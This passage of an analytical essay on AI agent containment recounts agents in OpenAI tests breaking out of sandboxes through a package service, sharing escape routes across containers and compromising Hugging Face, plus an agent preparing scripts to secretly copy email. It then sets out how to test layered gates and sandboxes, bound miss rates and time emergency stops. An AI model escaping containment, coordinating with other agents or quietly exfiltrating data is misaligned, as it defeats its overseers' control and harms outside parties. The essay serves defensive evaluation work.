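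But the package service had internet access, because it had to fetch packages. When agents found previously unknown flaws in it, they gained much of the access that OpenAI had withheld from their containers. OpenAI had carefully restricted the agents but had restricted the service they depended on much less carefully, contrary to Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only programs that are themselves trusted or confined.

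A second layer worked briefly. After one agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox, OpenAI's network controls blocked it from connecting directly to the internet. But the agent could still reach the package service, and it got out that way.

This also qualifies Anthropic's lesson about custom parts, because a part's age matters less than whether anyone has tested it in its current role. Artifactory is an established product for distributing packages, but OpenAI was relying on it to contain agents that were practising how to break into software.

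#### Separate agents could share information

OpenAI also assumed that agents in separate containers would work separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. As the investigators understand it, the service isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

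Many more agents can escape containment if they can share a way out. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out by itself. If they are isolated, about one gets out on average. If the first to succeed can tell the rest, and all of them can follow, there is a 70% chance that they all get out, or about 840 on average. A company that tests agents one at a time would never see this effect of sharing.

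The example leaves out part of the effect, because agents that share information can also find things that none would find alone. Wijk and colleagues saw agents run experiments to produce information for the others, at the risk of failing their own tasks.

A hundredfold reduction from better prevention might not be enough in these conditions. If it cut the number of agents looking for a way out from 1,200 to 12, all of them could still use a way out that one found.

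#### Warnings came before anyone acted

OpenAI's people and tools noticed the problem several times before the company stopped it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message exchange, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't grasp the significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
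| 4–5 July | The package service broke down, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the evaluation and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after testing resumed, and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Detection worked at least partly in May and June, but it only protects people if someone acts on what it finds.

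OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning of the incident, so this tests the system on a case whose answer OpenAI already knew. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the staff on call had again decided to let the run continue.

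#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. It limits these machines' network access separately at the sandbox and in the wider cluster. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, so that attackers have to defeat all of them at once. The July agents instead got past one control at a time over several days and kept what they had gained. Independence between the new controls is so far a design goal, which OpenAI supports by enforcing the controls in different places.

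Soon after the changes, on 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused further training of its latest model. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, detection had become much faster since the summer, but the response was still too slow.

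### Can sandboxing be enough?

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the July attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court had ruled on these claims when the state filed them.

The chief executive of Coder, which sells software environments for developers and agents, also blames how the sandbox was built. He argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. His company gains if readers conclude that they need a better sandbox. He also tried to grade OpenAI's environment on a public scale that scores seven layers of a sandbox, but mostly couldn't because OpenAI had publicly disclosed too little. He is therefore more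 confident about the configuration than his evidence allows.

He has a case, because two of OpenAI's decisions made the flaws much more harmful, even though nobody knew about the flaws and no configuration could have removed them. OpenAI had given the package service internet access and had let many workloads share one credential for it. Green adds that OpenAI left a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel unpatched when it rebuilt the service in July.

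People can blame any sandbox escape on bad configuration after it happens. If they treat every escape as proof of bad configuration, no escape can count as evidence against sandboxes. To test whether a well-configured sandbox can contain capable agents, someone would have to specify a good configuration first and then let such agents attack it.

The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that containing an agent in a virtual machine won't work. He quotes a tester whose experiment with one of OpenAI's cyber models convinced him that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough. The tester blames the number of features such machines have, since even a display adds something to attack.

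A reader's comment under the post quotes more of the tester's account, which is less bleak than Schneier's summary. The agent froze the whole machine but didn't escape from Firecracker, which its makers designed for security and gave few features. The tester thinks the agent might have escaped with more time. The result suggests that removing unneeded features makes escape harder even for a model of this kind, though one person's trial can't establish that Firecracker is safe.

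Cotra, one of the three investigators, doubts that such improvements can keep up with agents' capabilities. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motivations stay the same, will look for holes as hard as they can. She wants developers to train models that aren't driven to cheat. Her argument is weaker for a boundary small enough to check thoroughly.

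Green describes a way for attacks to spread between agents that a stronger sandbox wouldn't stop. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another, which changed what the recipients did. Email, workplace chat and shared documents could carry such instructions between ordinary companies' agents, giving an attack what it needs to spread itself. This could happen even if every sandbox worked as specified, because the agents are meant to read and write messages.

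Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, therefore argues in SC Media that the boundary has to be wider and include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. Anthropic's online service and OpenAI's package service were both such systems. His advice is hard to follow for an agent that sends email, since the boundary would have to include everyone who reads its messages.

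Some of the incidents in this dispute don't test sandboxing. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during security evaluations and got into real organisations' systems. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout distinguishes between models that defeat their isolation and models that use a route left open by mistake after being told that they are in a simulation. Anthropic's cases are of the second kind, because the evaluations were misconfigured. They show that people make configuration errors, but not what a capable agent can do to a working boundary.

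### What incident reports cannot show

Successful containment is rarely reported. When a sandbox stops a coding agent from contacting a stranger's server, the event is at most recorded in a log. Published escapes therefore can't be converted into a miss rate without knowing the number of attempts, since three escapes could come from five serious attempts or from 50,000. Published failure counts are also a poor way to compare products, because a widely used product with an open reporting programme will have more of them than an obscure one.

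Public reports also leave out failures. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state sued. Neither figure includes escapes that nobody noticed. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the larger figure as the number of times agents allegedly escaped containment, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks.

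Companies seldom report events that did no harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes one that OpenAI reported on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that its own training against prompt injection contributed to this. Even this report isn't evidence that a boundary held, because the agent never tested one.

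Outside investigators see only part of what happened. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, although the first signs date from the spring. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Axios reports that one of those agents had taken part in the attack, and the researchers believe it didn't deceive them but can't confirm this.

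They also studied the agents' behaviour rather than OpenAI's defences, and checking OpenAI's own report was outside their task. The public account of which controls existed and why they failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which engaged CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. METR has since listed what a thorough investigation would need, including, according to The Decoder, running the models involved to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

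## How can a layered design be shown to work?

To find out how often the coding agent's gate and sandbox both fail, which a diagram of the design can't show, the owner needs to map what the layers share, test the sandbox with the gate switched off, test the two together, run attacks designed to get past both, and time an emergency stop. The order matters because the owner learns from each step where to look in the next.

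### What the layers share

The map lists everything a layer needs in order to work, including the people who set it up. For the coding agent it might begin like this:

| Component | What the gate uses it for | What the sandbox uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| List of normal destinations | Recognising routine uploads | Permitting connections |
| The developer's computer and its kernel | Running the program that checks commands | Enforcing the limits |
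| The administrator's account | Changing the gate's settings | Changing the sandbox's settings |
| The judging model | Deciding on each command | Nothing |

The two layers share three of these four components, so a mistake in the list or a stolen administrator's password can defeat both at once.

The map should also show which layers each kind of action passes through. Diagrams usually show layers in a row, as if every action passed through all of them. If half the harmful actions pass through only the gate, the other half pass through only the sandbox, and each layer misses 10% of those it receives, then the design misses 10%, not the 1% it would miss if every action passed through both and the layers failed independently.

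A map of dependencies can show that two layers depend on each other, but it can't prove that they are independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, faults in quite different parts of the programs sometimes caused failures on the same inputs.

### What a sandbox score covers

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, provides a checklist for the containment half of the map. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over particular operations, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score, which the project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines in detail.

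| Score | Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | An open network |
| 1 | Cooperative | The program inside can ignore or avoid the limit | A list of forbidden commands |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program enforces it, and only the operator can change it | A filter that all traffic has to pass through |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The operating system enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Kernel rules on which files a program may open |
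| 4 | Structural | The thing to protect, or the means of reaching it, isn't in the sandbox | No network device; keys held by an outside program |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the owner can adjust each control. The taxonomy then derives ratings for seven threats. Data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all have a strength of at least 2. The coding agent can read its keys directly, so its credential strength is 1 at best and its protection against data theft is rated partial. According to georgebuilds, the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable keys, which gives a false sense of security.

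The strength scores rate mechanisms, not the policies that owners set for them. Claude Cowork kept the user's keys out of its virtual machine and enforced its list of approved destinations, so it would probably have counted as protected against data theft even though files left through one of those destinations. The second score might have given some sign of the problem, since its top grade requires a control that inspects the content of requests, but the threat ratings don't use that score.

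Level 4 also covers both a sandbox without a network device, which gives an attacker nothing to attack at that layer, and a virtual machine, which still depends on its hypervisor. When an owner combines two products, the taxonomy takes the higher score at each layer, but this does not show whether one fault could disable both products.

The guide treats scores based on documents as preliminary, and TechRadar's contributor found that nearly every published entry was scored this way. The project supplies a probe that tests a sandbox from the inside. The probe can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, and it wrongly reports that some virtual machines provide no isolation. The same contributor points out that no layer's score covers what happens after containment fails or how quickly a warning reaches a person.

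### Testing a layer as if everything before it had failed

An assume-compromise test treats the agent, and every layer before the one under test, as already defeated. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) gives a worked example. Parallax splits an agent into two programs. One runs the language model and can only propose actions. The other, the engine, does no planning and submits each proposal to a validator called Shield before carrying it out.

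Shield has up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules allow the action, refuse it or send it on.
2. A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier examine it, and either can refuse.
3. A separate language model judges the action without seeing the conversation behind it.
4. A person decides.

Fokou first ran the attacks through real models, two from Anthropic and a small one from Meta. The models refused every attack, with Shield on or off. A company could have reported those runs as a perfect record for the whole system, even though no harmful action had reached Shield. Fokou therefore left the model out and fed 280 harmful actions straight into the validator, as an attacker in full control of the agent could.

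In its default configuration, Shield blocked 277 of the 280 attacks (98.9%) and none of the 50 legitimate actions. In its strictest configuration, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the legitimate actions (36%). The default configuration exempts seven kinds of action, such as writing files and sending email, from the classifier, which often mistook harmless ones for attacks. The model judge checks those actions instead. All three missed attacks were ambiguous actions that the judge allowed.

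Shield is a partly learned prevention gate, although Fokou presents this as a test of an architectural boundary. The engine behind Shield has full access to the computer, so nothing further limits an action that Shield wrongly allows. Parallax does save a copy of a file before changing or deleting it, which helps with local damage but can't recall an email. To test the coding agent's sandbox, the owner has to switch off the gate as well, which Fokou did not do.

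Fokou also reached the 98.9% only after repairing gaps that early runs exposed, including credential files that no rule protected. The repairs added rules and 17 patterns, so the published figures partly measure how well the repairs fit known attacks. Yang's rule list, similarly patched, had a miss rate of about 6% on familiar actions and 53% on unfamiliar ones.

The tests also do not support every claim that Fokou makes for the design. Fokou claims that an attacker must defeat all the stages at once, but an action that the fixed rules allow runs immediately. Fokou also claims that the system stays safe without the model judge, which by default answers at most 100 times a day. But the judge stopped 73 of the 280 attacks, and both reported configurations included it.

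Shield checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. Fokou acknowledges this limit, which is the most serious one for a coding agent because such an agent mostly writes and runs programs.

Feeding actions into a validator can't show whether the agent could bypass it. Parallax partly tests for this each time it starts, by having the model's program try to write a file, read one, open a forbidden connection and access the engine. If any attempt succeeds, the system won't run. The check catches wrong settings but not unknown flaws, and any owner could copy it.

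The owner of the coding agent can run the larger test on a disposable copy of the computer with fake keys in the credential file. They run harmful commands directly in the sandbox and check whether a key arrives anywhere it shouldn't, including in a stranger's account at a permitted destination. This check is needed because an error message inside the sandbox shows only that one route failed.

### What a clean record proves

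Suppose no fake key gets out in n trials. If the sandbox's true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

To support a miss rate below 0.1%, the owner therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

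| Result | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 in 50 (Parallax's false alarms, default setting) | 5.8% |
| 0 in 280 (Parallax's misses, strictest setting) | 1.1% |
| 0 in 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.16% |

Parallax's measured false-alarm rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of 5.8%, at which 95% of tasks with 50 actions would trigger at least one false alarm. The true rate could be even higher, because the formula that gives 5.8% assumes randomly drawn cases, and Parallax's were handpicked.

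Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 100 rewordings of each of 30 commands, and the sandbox treats all rewordings of a command alike, then n is effectively 30 and the bound is nearly 10%. If the owner repairs the sandbox after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different sandbox. Repeating the old commands after the repair mostly shows that the repair worked.

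The trials also have to resemble real use, because three thousand one-minute trials are weak evidence about an agent that works for two days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI concluded that tests should match real runs in length and mix of situations.

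CrowdStrike's record of no escapes gives no bound at all until somebody attaches a number of trials to it.

Random trials don't measure the risk from an attacker who chooses which command to run. If one command in 10,000 gets through the sandbox, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random trials will never include it. The test record would be accurate and the 0.1% bound on the failure rate correct, but an attacker who knew which command to use would get through every time.

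### Testing the layers together

The joint test that takes the least work uses the same trials for both layers. For each harmful command, the tester records the gate's decision, then runs the command in the sandbox regardless of that decision. The results give each layer's miss rate and the share of commands that both layers miss.

Say the gate misses 300 of 3,000 commands and the sandbox misses 30 of the same 3,000. If the misses were independent, about three commands would get past both. If the tester finds 12, both layers miss 0.4% of commands, and the sandbox misses 4% of the 300 that the gate missed, compared with 1% of all commands.

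If no command gets past both the gate and the sandbox, the upper bound on the pair's failure rate is 0.1%. But the sandbox was the last defence against only 300 of the commands, so the bound on its own failure rate for such commands is 1%. If an attacker learned to get nearly everything past the gate, the evidence would support a bound closer to 1% than to 0.1%, and only if the new commands were no harder for the sandbox to stop.

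The owner should then repeat part of the test with the real agent and every control running. An agent tries something else when it is refused, and an error message from the sandbox may help it write a command that the gate accepts. This run should also include harmless tasks, because Alotaibi and colleagues found that a stack can refuse requests that none of its layers refuses alone.

Commands change after launch, so the measurement goes out of date. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI takes a closer look at a random 5% of the activity that its first monitoring stage has cleared, not counting traffic that always gets a closer review. The coding agent's owner could likewise review a random sample of the commands that the gate allows, to keep estimating what the gate misses.

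### Attacks aimed at what gets through

An adaptive test would naturally start with the commands that got past the gate in the joint test. The testers get these commands, the gate's rules and the list of destinations, and try to change one of the commands so that the sandbox also lets it through.

Testers should learn which layer stopped each attempt, because they can achieve much more with the same testing budget when they can work out how to get past one layer at a time.

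OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's September guidelines also call for attacks on every service a model could access during training. Such a test might have found the weakness in the package service that let agents escape in July.

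Testers who find a way through give the owner a specific flaw to repair. If they find none, the result shows only that those testers failed. It is of little use unless readers also know how many testers there were, what tools and knowledge they had, and how long they tried, so that they can compare the testers with a likely attacker. Models from the same family as the gate's judge may overlook the same commands as the judge, so they are a doubtful choice as the only testers.

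### From the first warning to an effective stop

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI set itself time limits in August 2026. An alert should go out within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

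By late October OpenAI was also moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for its most sensitive work, NDTV Profit reports. The last step, stopping the model, is the fastest. OpenAI says Control Room, a system it introduced on 9 November, halts a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research job's own shutdown fails. If every step took all the time allowed, though, an agent could continue for about an hour and a half.

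The measured times are better than the limits. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the September incident, it raised one within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But California alleges that this run continued for another two hours, and a 35-second stop helps only after someone orders it.

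OpenAI's guidelines partly deal with that by saying a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The rule wouldn't have helped in June, when staff did respond to an alarm and advised that the run could continue.

For the coding agent, an hour and a half is far too long to prevent the theft of a key, which takes about a second, but the response time determines how long a thief can use the key. The owner can measure this time with an unannounced drill in which a tester sends out a working key for a harmless test account and times the response. The response is complete only when the agent has halted, the programs it started have ended and the key no longer works. If the keys expire after 15 minutes anyway, a slow response does less harm.

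### Two ways to assemble the argument

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that the software around the model should enforce a set of conditions on every run. Some of these conditions prevent harm, and the paper includes sandboxes as well as gates among them. The others require proof that the agent did what it was supposed to do.

Proof that a task is finished has to be hard evidence, which a fixed program can check without trusting the model. A fresh run of the tests is hard evidence. An agent's statement that the tests passed is soft evidence, because accepting it means trusting the model. The software accepts a task as finished only when the record contains hard evidence for each requirement. This addresses false reports of success by the agent, which a sandbox can't. Of the 12 agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined, only two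 documented a check of this kind.

The record is a chain in which each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Altering one entry breaks the match with all the later ones. The chain doesn't reveal events that nobody logged. An intruder who can rewrite the whole chain can also recompute the hashes, so at least the latest hash has to be stored where the intruder can't change it.

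The contract is weakest on layers. Ng and colleagues state that each layer operates independently, and their proposition about combining checks assumes that the programs verifying the evidence are independent of one another, so a deployer who adopted the contract would still have to run the joint test.

The alternative is a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for now, because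 it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The proposal covers alignment, containment and monitoring, so it has room to address whether they fail together. It also gives several senior managers a veto each, according to IT之家, and holds those who run the training accountable for the argument in their performance reviews. Having several vetoes may help less than it seems to, since managers who read the same document can all miss the same gap. The guidelines apply to training, so a company deploying a coding agent can borrow the structure but has to supply its own evidence.

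The two proposals fit together fairly well. The contract determines whether one finished run is accepted, and reviewers of a safety case can use its records to check whether the conditions held in earlier runs. Only the safety case has to cover future runs, including those in which an attacker picks the command.

### The argument for the coding agent

The owner's safety case might start from the claim that no command can send the cloud keys to a stranger. If the list of destinations includes a package registry where anyone can open an account, that is enough to refute the claim before any testing. A single trial that assumes the agent is compromised and publishes a fake key to the registry would confirm this, and the claim would still be false even if thousands of trials against other destinations found no leak.

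The owner could argue that the gate will catch such uploads, but the case would depend on a joint miss rate that an attacker can change. Credential isolation is easier to defend, because the owner has to show that the keys never enter the sandbox. A reviewer can check this by reading the code and settings of the short program that holds the keys, and a probe can look for stray copies each time the agent starts.

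The agent can still misuse the cloud service through that program. If the keys belong to a test account, the worst outcome is a damaged test system, and the owner may decide that no further evidence is needed. If the keys give access to the live database, the gate is again the main protection against a destructive command, and the owner needs the joint test, the adaptive test and a recent backup that somebody has restored.
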